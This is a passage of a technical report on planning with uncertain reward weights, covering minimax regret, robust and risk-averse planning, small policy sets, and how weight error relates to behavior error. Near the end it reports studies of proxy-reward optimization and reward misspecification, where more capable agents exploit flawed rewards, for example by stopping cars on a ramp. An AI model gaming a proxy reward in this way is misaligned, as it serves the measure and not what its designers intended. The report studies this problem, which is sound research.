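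Among the four routes, B has the smallest maximum regret, 1, but choosing randomly between B and C can lower it. If the robot takes B with probability 6/7 and C with probability 1/7, its expected regret is 6/7, or about 0.857, at both ends of the range, ρ = 0.4 and ρ = 2.5. Making C slightly more likely would raise the expected regret at 0.4, and making it slightly less likely would raise it at 2.5. The regret on a single trip can still be higher than this average. If ρ is 0.4, one trip in seven goes along C and has a regret of 3.6. Grand-Clément adds that random policies can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments.

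The mixture is optimal only on the boundary ρ = 2, where B and C tie. Suppose an adversary chooses the weights to maximize the robot's regret and can also randomize. If it picks 0.4 with probability 5/21 and 2.5 with probability 16/21, the mean of ρ is exactly 2. Every mixture of B and C then has an expected regret of 6/7, and no policy does better. In general, a policy's expected regret is linear both in its feature counts and in the adversary's probabilities, so the minimax theorem applies. A minimax-regret policy therefore always maximizes expected return for some belief over the weight set, namely the least favorable one.

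Regret also has the scaling problem, because it is measured in the same units as the reward. Comparing regrets under different weight vectors therefore requires a common scale. If the designer fixes the weight on mud at 1 instead of the weight on time, the best mixture becomes *B* with probability 6/7 and *A* with probability 1/7.

If the robot must commit to a single route, minimax regret can select one that isn't optimal for any weights. When the range of ρ is widened to 0–4.5, the maximum regrets are 21 for A, 5 for B, 6 for C and 4.75 for D, so the robot takes D. Anyone who tried to infer weights from this choice would find none that fit. If the robot can randomize, it no longer chooses D, because taking B two-thirds of the time and C otherwise lowers the maximum regret to 3.33. Oh and Kim observe that a minimax-regret mixture needs only potentially optimal policies.

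### Computing the policy

Written out in full, the problem is to choose feature counts μ and a number δ, and to minimize δ subject to

w · μ′ − w · μ ≤ δ for every w in W and every rival policy's feature counts μ′.

There are infinitely many constraints, but only a few of them matter. Regan and Boutilier find these by *constraint generation*, which alternates between two problems. The first finds the best μ for the constraints collected so far. The second takes the adversary's side and looks for the weight vector and rival policy that give this μ the most regret. If that regret is larger than δ, the pair becomes a new constraint. Starting from an arbitrary choice of A, the robot's problem takes three rounds:

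| Round | Robot's plan | δ so far | Adversary's ρ | Rival | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 2.5 | C | 9 |
| 2 | C | 0 | 0.4 | A | 3.6 |
| 3 | B (6/7) and C (1/7) | 0.857 | 0.4 or 2.5 | A or C | 0.857 |

From the second round on, the answer lies between δ and the adversary's regret, and the search ends when the two are equal. A designer can stop earlier and still have a bound on how far the plan is from the best one.

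The adversary's problem is the hard part because the adversary has to choose the weights and the rival at once, and the product w · μ′ makes the problem non-convex. Finding the rival for fixed weights is ordinary planning, and finding the weights for a fixed rival is a linear program. Regan and Boutilier solve the joint problem as a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for each action in each state. They explain that the usual method of working backwards step by step fails because it would let the adversary pick new rewards at every step, when the true rewards are unknown but fixed.

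Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, as Oh and Kim report. No known algorithm can compute such a policy for every problem in time polynomial in the problem's size.

This is less of a problem for a designer with a few named features. Regret is convex in the weights, so a policy's maximum regret is always reached at a corner of the weight set. If the designer can list the corners, the planner can compute V(w) at each one and put them all into a single linear program. An interval for each of ten weights gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, which is manageable, but a process with ten states and five actions has 50 rewards, and an interval for each gives about 10¹⁵ corners.

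Xu and Mannor also found a linear program that works when the designer has a list of the potentially optimal policies, which can be enumerated as described in the previous section. According to Oh and Kim, this program has one group of constraints for each policy on the list. So the computation is manageable if either the list of corners or the list of policies is short.

### Regan and Boutilier's experiments

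Regan and Boutilier wanted to know how precisely a user has to specify a reward before the planner can find a good policy. They generated 20 random processes with ten states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each of the 50 state-action pairs had its own reward, known only to lie in an interval. In this report's terms, each pair was a separate feature with an unknown weight.

The program then asked a simulated user questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b was the midpoint of that reward's interval, so each answer halved the interval. It chose each question by one of two rules. Under the first, it asked about the widest interval. Under the second, it multiplied each interval's width by how often the current plan, or the adversary's rival policy, visited that state-action pair, and asked about the pair with the largest product. The researchers tested each rule with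 both maximin and minimax-regret planning.

Minimax regret with the second rule did best. On average, its true loss was close to zero after fewer than 50 questions, and its maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100, which proved that the policy was optimal. The regret-based plans also lost much less than the maximin plans under the true rewards. Except at the very start, minimax regret with the second rule even beat the maximin planners on worst-case return, which they were maximizing, because its questions removed the uncertainty that mattered.

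When the questions ended, the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. The program had asked no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few. Asking about the widest interval instead reduced the total length to 15.6% of the original but lowered the regret more slowly. A maximum regret of zero means that the whole remaining weight set lies inside one optimality region, and the rewards could still vary a great deal within that region.

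A second test simulated allocating computing resources to two servers, with 90 states and ten actions. The regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. These covered on average about 106 of the 900 state-action pairs, or 12%, whereas the maximin planner's questions covered 68%.

The simulated users never made a mistake. Exact computation was practical only for small processes, so Regan and Boutilier also tried an approximation that drops the yes-or-no requirement from the adversary's problem. Its average error in minimax regret was well under 10% on random processes, and on the server problem each computation took less than three seconds.

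### Risk-averse planning over a belief

Expected return ignores the spread of a belief, and worst-case rules ignore its probabilities. Several methods lie in between.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* in 2017. Their method treats the weights that a designer chose with certain environments in mind as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot infers a posterior, an updated belief over the true weights. If the designer never considered lava because no test map contained any, lava's weight remains highly uncertain under the posterior. The robot then samples weight vectors from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, which keeps it away from lava.

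*Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning*, which Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik introduced in 2020, makes the degree of caution adjustable. It maximizes

λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst part of the belief),

where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1 and decides what share of the belief counts as the worst part. For a finite process and a finite sample of weight vectors, this is again a linear program.

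Suppose that ρ is 0.4 or 2.5 with equal probability and that the worst part is the worst half. All routes except C cost more at 2.5, and C costs the same at both, so the worst half is always ρ = 2.5. The robot then behaves as if ρ were 2.5 − 1.05λ. At λ = 1, this effective ρ is the mean, 1.45, and the robot takes B. At λ = 0, it is 2.5, and the robot takes C. The robot switches routes at λ of about 0.48, where the effective ρ equals the old boundary of 2. Changing the risk parameter can therefore change the optimal route, just as changing a weight can.

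*Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* takes another intermediate approach, using criteria that trade off optimism against pessimism. For example, a planner might maximize the return it can reach with 90% probability. The paper solves the problem efficiently for some forms of uncertainty but finds it highly intractable for others.

### Preparing a few policies

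All of these rules are for a robot that must commit to one policy (or one mixture) before anyone knows the weights. If the designer can prepare several policies and pick one later, the losses shrink quickly.

The robot's best pair of routes is B and C. If the company learns ρ on the morning of the delivery and picks the better of the two, its regret is at most 0.4. Adding route A reduces the regret to zero. The number of policies needed depends on the shape of the trade-off. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) distinguishes three cases for two objectives. If the objectives agree, one policy is enough. If the best trade-offs lie on a straight line, two corner policies and their mixtures cover them all. If the line bends outward, as the robot's does at B, intermediate policies are also necessary.

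Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study this problem for a finite list of possible models that may differ in both rewards and transitions. They want a small set of policies because a hospital must validate each treatment protocol and a rescue team must practice each plan. Given a number k, their algorithm searches for the k deterministic policies that minimize the maximum regret, assuming that someone identifies the true model just before the policy starts. On every benchmark, adding the second policy produced the largest drop in regret, and on two benchmarks it removed all the regret.

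One benchmark, on machine maintenance, comes close to the setting of uncertain weights because only the costs of labor and materials vary. With 18 combinations of costs, Lutz and colleagues compared planning for the average model with the best single deterministic policy:

| States | Maximum regret when planning for the average | Lowest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 580 | 555 |
| 51 | 220 | 203 |
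| 501 | 63.3 | 59.9 |

Mean-weight planning was only 5% to 8% worse by this measure, even though it isn't designed to limit regret. In all three versions, one of the policies optimal for a single combination of costs did as well as the best policy. On the other benchmarks, where the transitions or the layout also vary, planning for the average sometimes did much worse. In a taxi problem, its maximum regret was 35.4 when 12.5 was possible.

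In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Engelen, Junges and colleagues find the same pattern when only the transitions are uncertain. In a simulated data center, the estimated maximum regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. They also don't assume that someone reveals the true model, so the system has to try out its policies and compare the results, which takes longer with more policies. With ten policies and 10,000 trials, only about half the runs identified the best one, although the recommended policy was nearly as good. A robot with uncertain *weights* can't learn this way unless it receives some signal of the true reward, such as a customer's complaint.

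In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) build such a set for language models that balance objectives like helpfulness and harmlessness. They want every possible weight vector to have at least one nearly optimal model in the set. Their method lays a grid over the weights, trains a model for a grid point only if the existing models might not cover it, and then removes redundant models. This works because a policy trained for one weight vector loses little under a nearby one. The earlier bound on the loss from a flip is similar.

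For d objectives, the set provably needs at most d(2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1) models, where μ and α control the allowed error. This limit doesn't depend on the number of optimality regions, but it is generous. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows about 557 models for two objectives and over 230,000 for three. In practice, the method's sets generally came closer to optimal than sets of the same size from evenly spaced or random weights.

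Kim and colleagues also give a reason to offer people finished policies instead of weights. A user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may ask for weights of (0.75, 0.25) and get a model that doesn't behave as they expected. With a short menu of policies, the user can compare how they behave directly.

### Objections to worst-case planning

Critics usually complain that robust plans are too conservative. Engelen and colleagues note that the hardest environments can dominate a robust policy even when they are unlikely. Minimax regret is less extreme than maximin, but unlikely values can still strongly affect it. If the designer of the delivery robot raises the upper limit on ρ from 2.5 to 4.5 as a precaution, C's share of the mixture rises from 14% to 56%. Percentile and risk-averse methods give unlikely weights less influence, but they require probabilities,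 and a designer who had good ones might not have chosen worst-case planning.

A narrow weight set may leave out the true weights, and the guarantee covers only the weights in the set. If the true ρ is 6, the mixture with a guaranteed regret of at most 0.857 has a regret of 6.86, eight times as much. The choice of limits can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule, and the planner usually has to choose them by judgment, without being able to check them.

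With more than one policy, it matters whether the set of weights includes values between its extremes. If ρ can only be 0.4 or 2.5, the best pair of routes is A and C, which has no regret. If ρ can also be 1, A and C both cost 10 there, while B costs 8, so the pair's regret is 2. Testing the ends of the range is enough for a single policy but not for the better of two, because their combined regret can peak in the middle.

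Regret also depends on options that the robot doesn't take. If the weight again ranges from 0 to 4.5 and D is closed, B has the smallest maximum regret of any single route, 5, compared with 6 for C. C's maximum regret is higher mainly because A is so much faster when mud doesn't matter. If the city then closes A as well, C's maximum regret falls to 4 while B's stays at 5, so the robot switches from B to C even though it wasn't using A. Maximin and mean-weight planning never switch routes because an unused one closes, since each route's score depends only on its own features. Such a switch is awkward for someone who wants to read stable priorities from behavior, but reasonable for someone who wants to limit how much better the robot could have done.

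The hardness results describe the worst case, and the maintenance problems were much easier. The algorithm of Lutz and colleagues took nine seconds to find the best single policy for 501 states and prove it was the best. Finding the best pair took up to about 100 seconds in the largest versions, which had about 500 states or 100 models. But on some of their grid problems with only 36 to 64 states, the algorithm hadn't finished after five minutes, so the number of states alone is a poor predictor of difficulty.

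### What a robust plan hides

A robust plan is a single policy, which alone doesn't show whether any boundary crosses the weight set. For example, mean-weight planning sends the robot along B both when ρ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 2.5 and when it is equally likely to be 1 or 1.9. In the first case, a different route would be better for either value, while in the second, B is best for both values.

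The maximum regret is worth reporting along with the plan, since it is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The adversary's choice is also useful. For B, the adversary chooses ρ = 2.5 with C as the rival, so the designer learns about the boundary at 2. The designer doesn't learn about the boundary at 0.5, where the rival is A, because the regret on that side is at most 0.4. If A crosses the school playground described earlier, the designer would still want to know that a plausible value of ρ makes A optimal.

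Checking for boundaries directly is not difficult once the designer has a list of policies. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy (2016), in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, compare policies in pairs. They first check whether one policy is at least as good as the other on every feature. If not, a linear program finds the smallest value of w · (μ₁ − μ₂) over the weight set. If this value is not negative, policy 1 is at least as good throughout the set, and the algorithm doesn't need to ask the user. The same test with the policies swapped checks whether policy 2 is at least as good throughout. If neither is, the surface on which they tie cuts through the set, and the algorithm asks the user which policy is better. It then removes the part of the set where the other policy would be better.

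To choose a question, the program draws 1,000 random weight vectors from the remaining set and picks the pair of policies that splits them most evenly. In one small example, the activities in a person's home town and at the beach count as either sporting or artistic. Asking which quality matters more cuts the square of possible weights in half.

Two questions would determine the delivery robot's route. "Would you wait two more minutes to avoid four metres of mud?" decides between A and B, and "Would you wait another four minutes to avoid the last two metres?" decides between B and C. D needs no question because B is better throughout the range. A and C also tie inside the weight set, at ρ = 1, but this is not a boundary because B is better than both there. To list only the weights where the optimal policy changes, a designer has to check each tie against the other policies.

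Asking only the questions that affect the current plan saves effort, but the answers may not be enough for the next plan. Zilberstein and colleagues deliberately ask about hypothetical outcomes that may be impossible under any current policy, because the patients, the supply of organs and the available policies can all change. This took roughly 40 comparisons per person and gave them weights that they can reuse. Suppose instead that a program stops at zero regret after learning that ρ is between 0.6 and 1.9, because B is best throughout that range. If the city then opens route E from the earlier example, the best route is no longer certain, because the boundary between E and B, at about 0.67, falls inside the range.

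## Simulated planners: weight error against behavior error

In a simulation, researchers choose the true weights, so they can give the planner a slightly wrong weight vector and measure both how far it is from the true one and how much worse the resulting plan is. If weights divide into regions with the same optimal behavior, the size of the weight error should often be a poor predictor of how much worse the plan is.

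### Equivalence regions on a factory floor

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, planned paths for a robot in an industrial facility. A user draws rules on the map, such as areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits, and the robot may break a rule if this saves enough time. The best path minimizes travel time plus a penalty for each rule. Each penalty is a hidden weight multiplied by the number of steps on the planner's grid that break the rule. The weight on time is always 1, as in many of the delivery robot examples.

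Two weight vectors are equivalent here if the same path is optimal for both. The *equivalence region* of a vector contains all the vectors equivalent to it, so this region is a slice through the path's optimality region.

Wilde and colleagues prove that counting these regions is #P-hard, so a fast way to count them would also solve a large class of counting problems thought to be intractable. If every road has its own rule, every path has a region, just as every policy can have one when each state-action pair has its own feature. Counting the regions is therefore as hard as counting the paths, which was already known to be #P-hard. In practice, the researchers sample weight vectors and collect the paths the planner returns.

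Recruited participants drew the rules for the simulations, and simulated users with known weights answered the program's questions. The three sets of rules had 26, 41 and 52 weights. In each round, the program showed two paths and the simulated user picked one, sometimes wrongly. One version of the program chose questions that would rule out as many likely regions as possible. The other used an earlier method, which tries to rule out as much of the weight space's volume as possible. Within 30 questions, the region-based version settled on the right path in 70% of 180 trials, compared with 40% for the volume-based one.

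Wilde and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the regions, which vary drastically. A question can remove much of one huge region without ruling out any path.

### Thousands of weight vectors, few paths

The same researchers then compared the two kinds of error directly. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, define them as

weight error = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity of the estimated and true weights),

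path error = (true cost of the planned path) / (lowest possible true cost) − 1.

The weight error is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A path error of 0.1 means that the path costs 10% more than the best one. If the delivery robot's true weights are (1, 0.55), the two vectors that we compared with them earlier have these errors:

| Estimate | Weight error | Route | Path error |
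|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.45) | 0.0016 | A | 0.028 |
| (1, 1.95) | 0.086 | B | 0 |

Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car that shares a three-lane road with another vehicle. The four features were the car's heading, position in the lane, speed and distance from the other vehicle. The weight errors were spread evenly, while the path errors fell into nearly discrete values, even though the car can steer and accelerate by any amount. Regions would produce this pattern, because all the vectors in a region have the same path error.

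Some of the clustering may come from the planner, however. Its numerical optimizer sometimes returns suboptimal paths, so the researchers also precomputed a list of paths and used one of these whenever it was better than the optimizer's path. Weight vectors for which this happened could lead only to paths on the list.

In another task, a mobile robot used 19 reward weights, one for travel time and 18 for areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable. For each of three start and goal pairs, randomly sampling weights produced only 5 to 32 distinct paths. Even if each weight could take only two values, there would be 524,288 weight vectors, so a great many vectors must share a path. The true number of paths may be higher, since random sampling easily misses thin regions of weight space.

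With so few paths, a program can learn the right behavior without learning the weights. Wilde and colleagues compared questions that reduce uncertainty about the weights with questions that show the two paths for which a mistake would be worst. In the mobile-robot task, both methods estimated the weights equally badly. But the second method found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while the first still had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight. In Regan and Boutilier's tests with simulated users, regret also reached zero while most of the reward uncertainty remained.

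In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) found an even larger gap in a driving task with ten features. Their simulated users moved a slider to show how much they preferred one path to another. After 20 questions chosen by regret, the learned weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the true ones (an angle of about 41°), yet the learned behavior earned almost exactly the highest possible reward. Matching the best trajectory exactly was easier than in a fully continuous problem, because the experiment used a precomputed set of 200 trajectories.

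### Which error predicts behavior on a new map?

A path error describes one situation, whereas a weight error is the same everywhere, so one might expect the weight error to be the better guide to new situations. Wilde and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 40 simulated users and 200 estimates of each user's weights. They computed both errors in a training situation, then measured the path error in test situations. For the car, there were five of these, each with the other vehicle starting in a different state. The table shows how strongly each training error correlated with the path error in the tests:

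| Task | Training path error | Weight error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driving, more features | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot | no correlation | no correlation |

In the driving tasks, moving the other vehicle changes the feature counts of the paths, which shifts the boundaries. If the shift is small, most estimates stay on the same side of each boundary, so an estimate that worked in training usually still works. The weight error does not show where the boundaries are.

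Wilde and colleagues point out that the mobile robot's features are local. If no sensible path for a trip comes near a marked area, the weight on that area can take almost any value without changing the path. The trip's optimality region therefore extends far in that direction, and even a perfect path leaves the weight unknown. That weight could matter on the next trip, which may go right past the area. Weight error doesn't reliably predict the path on a given trip either, because it combines errors in all 19 weights and only a few of them matter on any one trip.

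In the four-feature driving task, the test error was zero for weight errors between 0 and 0.01. An error of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 11.5°, so either the regions around the true weights must have been fairly wide, or the paths on the other side of any boundary must have been almost equally good. An error of 0.01 isn't a safe threshold for other problems, since an error of 0.0016 was enough to change the route in the delivery robot's table.

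The correlation of 0.92 has not held up well as a general result. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, repeated the comparison with randomly generated situations in three tasks. They calculated a separate correlation for each of 1,000 combinations of user and situation, and these are the averages:

| Task | Weight similarity and reward | Training reward and test reward |
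|---|---|---|
| Steering a car-like robot | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks with a robot arm | 0.45 | 0.80 |

For driving, the correlation between training and test reward is 0.48, about half the earlier figure for path error. Differences in experimental design could explain part of the difference. The 2020 experiment reports one correlation for each task and includes users with negative weights, some of whom want the car not to follow the road. A few such extreme users could raise the overall correlation. The 2023 experiment uses only non-negative weights. Its individual correlations range from below zero to nearly 1, so the averages are a poor guide to any single case.

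One of their examples shows how an estimate can be good in one place and bad in another. A robot moves at constant speed along curves of limited tightness, and its two features are the length of the path and its jerk, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally far from them, with a cosine similarity of 0.98:

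| Estimate | Extra cost, original goal | Extra cost, new goal |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 8.9% | 0% |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large at any cosine similarity below 1. This is consistent with the earlier bound on the reward lost in a flip. That bound shrinks as the two weight vectors approach each other, but it also depends on the distance between the two policies' feature counts, and the theorem allows environments in which this distance has no upper limit.

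### The limits of simulated users

Researchers assign each simulated user a weight vector. The user cares only about the listed features and makes mistakes according to a formula, so a path error of zero means that the path is best for that simulated user. A real passenger might care about something that isn't on the list. Neither error can be computed for a real person, because both formulas require the true weights. Tests with people have to measure something else, such as how well the learned weights predict new choices.

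The finding that many weight vectors lead to the same path concerns only the planner and the map, so it doesn't depend on the simulated users.

Path error is also limited, because it depends only on the best path. With weights of (1, 0.6), the delivery robot ranks its routes B, A, D, C. With (1, 1.9), it ranks them B, C, D, A. If either vector is the true one, the other has a path error of zero. But if B closes, the robot takes A under the first vector and C under the second.

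Some researchers therefore compare whole rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a coefficient that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviors matches a person's. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes a method of choosing questions. With one of its measures, the method aims to learn only the ranking that the reward produces. Matching a whole ranking is a stricter test than matching the best path, but it still doesn't require the exact weights.

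### Interpolating between two rewards

Karwowski and colleagues also base their measure of distance on rankings. They first remove the part of each reward that adds the same amount to every policy's return, such as the 3 we added to both cell colors earlier. They then measure the angle between what remains of the two rewards. This *projected angle* is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

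Their experiments use decision processes small enough for standard planning methods: grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff along one edge, trees, and random processes with between 2 and 512 states. The rewards depend only on the state reached, so we can treat each state as a feature and its reward as a weight. For each process, they draw two random rewards, R₀ and R₁, and set a random share of the values to zero. R₀ is the true reward. The agent trains on *proxy* rewards that lie on the line between the two:

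Rₜ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, with t from 0 to 1.

Each run uses ten proxies. Because optimality regions are convex, the line never returns to a region that it has left.

Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the flip in a process with two states and two actions. Its polytope is a four-sided figure in the plane, with one corner for each deterministic policy. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below a critical value, training ends at the corner that is best for the true reward. Above that value, the policy switches to a different corner. At the critical angle, the proxy leaves the region of rewards where the first corner is optimal, so the angle depends on the process and on the direction in which the reward changes.

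### Optimization pressure and flips

Karwowski and colleagues ran these experiments mainly to study Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For each proxy, they gradually increased the *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly the policy favors actions that score well on the proxy. They did this by lowering the temperature α, for example in the entropy-regularized planning described earlier. Across 30,400 data points, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

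This fall happens while the weights stay the same. Suppose that the delivery robot plans with (1, 0.45) when the true weights are (1, 0.55):

| Temperature α | Probability of route A | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 25% | 8.31 |
| 1 | 50% | 7.37 |
| 0.35 | 64% | 7.23 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 7.28 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 7.30 |

At first, more pressure helps because the robot gives up C and D, which are poor choices under both weight vectors. After that, the robot mostly replaces trips along B with trips along A, which are better under the proxy but not under the true weights. A flip instead compares two weight vectors for a planner that always optimizes fully. Changing its weights from (1, 0.55) to (1, 0.45) raises the true cost from 7.1 to 7.3 in a single jump.

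If the proxy lies in the same region as the true reward, full optimization leads to the truly best policy, so the true return can't end below an earlier peak. A fall that persists under full optimization therefore means that a boundary separates the proxy from the true reward. But crossing a boundary doesn't always produce a fall, because the true return may rise all the way and still end lower than it could have. The share of proxies that caused flips could therefore be considerably higher than 19.3%.

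In a separate set of random processes, as in the driving experiments, the distance between two rewards only weakly predicted its effects. Larger angles tended to go with larger falls, but the correlation was 0.29, so the angle accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of states made no significant difference.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping the optimization early. Suppose the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. At each step, they divide the gain in proxy return by the distance the policy moves in the polytope. Once this ratio falls below sin θ times the length of the projected proxy, the earlier policy has a higher return under some reward within the angle θ, so the agent stops. The calculation is the same as for the flip distance, but applied to two successive policies instead of two corners. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every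 case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment.

### Continuous problems

The proof that regions have flat sides and that some have nonzero width relies on a polytope with finitely many corners. A car or a robot arm has infinitely many possible paths, whose feature counts can form a curve instead.

Suppose the delivery robot crosses an open field and can choose any amount of mud m between 0 and 2 metres, with a travel time of 6 + (2 − m)² minutes. With the weight on time fixed at 1 and the weight on mud at ρ, the weighted sum of time and mud is smallest at m = 2 − ρ/2 for values of ρ up to 4. Every change in ρ within this range now changes the path, but a small change in ρ changes it only slightly. If the true ρ is 1 and the robot plans with 1.1, it crosses 1.45 metres of mud instead of 1.5, and the true weighted sum rises by the equivalent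 of only 0.0025 minutes. Each of these paths is optimal for only one direction of the weight vector, so the regions are now rays. The exception is the mud-free path, which is optimal for every ρ from 4 upwards because the robot can't cross less than zero metres of mud.

With obstacles, changing the weights can again make the optimal path jump. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a robot that passes an obstacle on the longer side. A range of weights produces the same path, the tightest possible one around the obstacle, until the weight on length is high enough for the robot to switch sides. The path can't shift gradually from one side to the other because it would have to go through the obstacle. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) cites a related theorem, which guarantees that weighted sums can reach every efficient trade-off only if the costs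 are convex and continuous. As the weights change, a continuous planner's behavior can therefore vary smoothly over some ranges, stay the same over others and jump at a few points.

This uneven response makes evenly spaced weights a poor way to explore a planner. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) tests seven evenly spaced weight vectors on a car-like robot that trades path length against discomfort. The resulting paths were very similar and left a large gap in the trade-offs they covered. The paper's own method resembles optimistic linear support. With three features, three vectors chosen by this method had a median regret of 0.17, against 0.23 for ten evenly spaced ones. With two features, ten chosen vectors reduced the regret to zero, so a few paths were enough even though the weights could take infinitely many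 values.

Recent simulations mostly train a policy for each setting of the weights, so their results combine the effects of the weights with those of the training. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) varies one weight at a time for a simulated human arm that reaches for targets. If the weight on distance to the target is too small, the arm may fail, and the threshold depends on how the simulation models physical effort. Without an effort term, a large bonus for success did not reduce the success rate. Raising the bonus from 8 to 50 and then 100 lengthened training from 12 million steps to 17 million and then 24 million. Maps of optimal policies don't show this increase in training time.

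In *MAPL* (2026), which trains walking robots, large weights on velocity and stability led to similarly high returns even when the weights differed quite a bit in size. The paper concludes that designers mainly need to give the more influential criteria larger weights. This fits with wide regions, but similar returns don't prove that the robots moved the same way.

*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses an even looser standard. In its simulations, a system learned users' weights imperfectly, estimating about 0.54 for one user whose true weight was 0.60, but it identified the most important preference in all 25 runs. The paper treats this as the result that matters in operation. Identifying the top preference rules out the worst mistakes, such as putting speed first for a patient who cares most about safety, but it doesn't guarantee the right plan. The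 delivery robot takes different routes under the weights (1, 0.45) and (1, 0.55), even though time has the largest weight in both.

The range of good weights can also be narrow. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tests a weighted sum that steers an already trained robot policy towards a requested route. The weighted sum did best only when its weight was near 1. At much larger weights, the robot ignored the requested route but still completed its task as often as it had without steering, so the problem would not have been visible from the success rate alone. The best weight also depended on the step size, a setting of the steering algorithm that isn't part of the reward. A weight of 1 was best with a step size of 8, but its score dropped to 55.6% with a step size of 32, where a weight of 0.1 did better.

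## Trained agents and published reward functions

The cones apply to a planner that always returns an optimal policy. Many agents instead get their policies from reinforcement learning, in which they try out actions and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the policy towards higher return. The resulting policy is often good but not optimal, and many training methods also deliberately smooth it with an entropy bonus or a similar term.

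We can work out what a small shortfall does to the map. Suppose training guarantees only that a policy's return is within ε of the best. The policy π is then a possible result for every w with

w · (μ(π) − μ(π′)) ≥ −ε for every policy π′.

Each side of the region moves outwards, so neighboring regions overlap. If the delivery robot can end up with a route up to half a minute worse than the best one, training could leave it on either A or B for any ρ between 0.375 and 0.625. An exact planner would switch between them at 0.5. If the route can be a full minute worse, the robot could end up on D at ρ = 2, although D is never optimal.

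When ε is small, each boundary becomes a narrow band of weights in which the details of training determine the agent's behavior. But training can fall short of the optimum by much more than a small ε, and then a change in behavior may be unrelated to any boundary.

### Jumps while the reward stays the same

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents in an 11 by 11 grid, where a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in a random cell in a share α of the practice runs and in the top left corner in the rest. For every α above 0 and every discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, the same policies are optimal, namely those that take a shortest path to the cheese.

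The trained agents learned to go straight for the cheese in stages. At first they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Many then learned to head for the top left corner and pick up the cheese if it lay on the way. They went straight for the cheese only later. Each stage lasted a long time before a quick change to the next.

With a higher γ, agents took longer to reach the second stage, and with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7 they skipped it. A ten-step detour reduces the return by 26% at γ = 0.97 but only 10% at γ = 0.99, so an agent has less to gain from a shorter path at the higher value. Someone who stopped every run at the same step and plotted behavior against γ could see a sharp change and mistake it for a boundary, even though the optimal policies are identical throughout.

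### Misweighted rewards and more capable agents

An older paper, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describes jumps that are easy to confuse with flips. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed "proxy" rewards in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then scored each agent with a separate true reward. Only four of the nine proxies had the right features and the wrong weights:

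| Simulation | What the proxy underweights | Does the true reward fall as the agent's network grows? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Health cost | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No |

The other five proxies change what the reward measures. One of them rewards the average speed of the cars, although the true aim is a short average commute. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stop it on the ramp. Stopping it keeps the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast but leaves its passengers stuck. Adjusting the weights wouldn't make this reward measure commute time, because commute time isn't one of its features. The true reward fell in four of these five cases, compared with one of the four misweighted ones.

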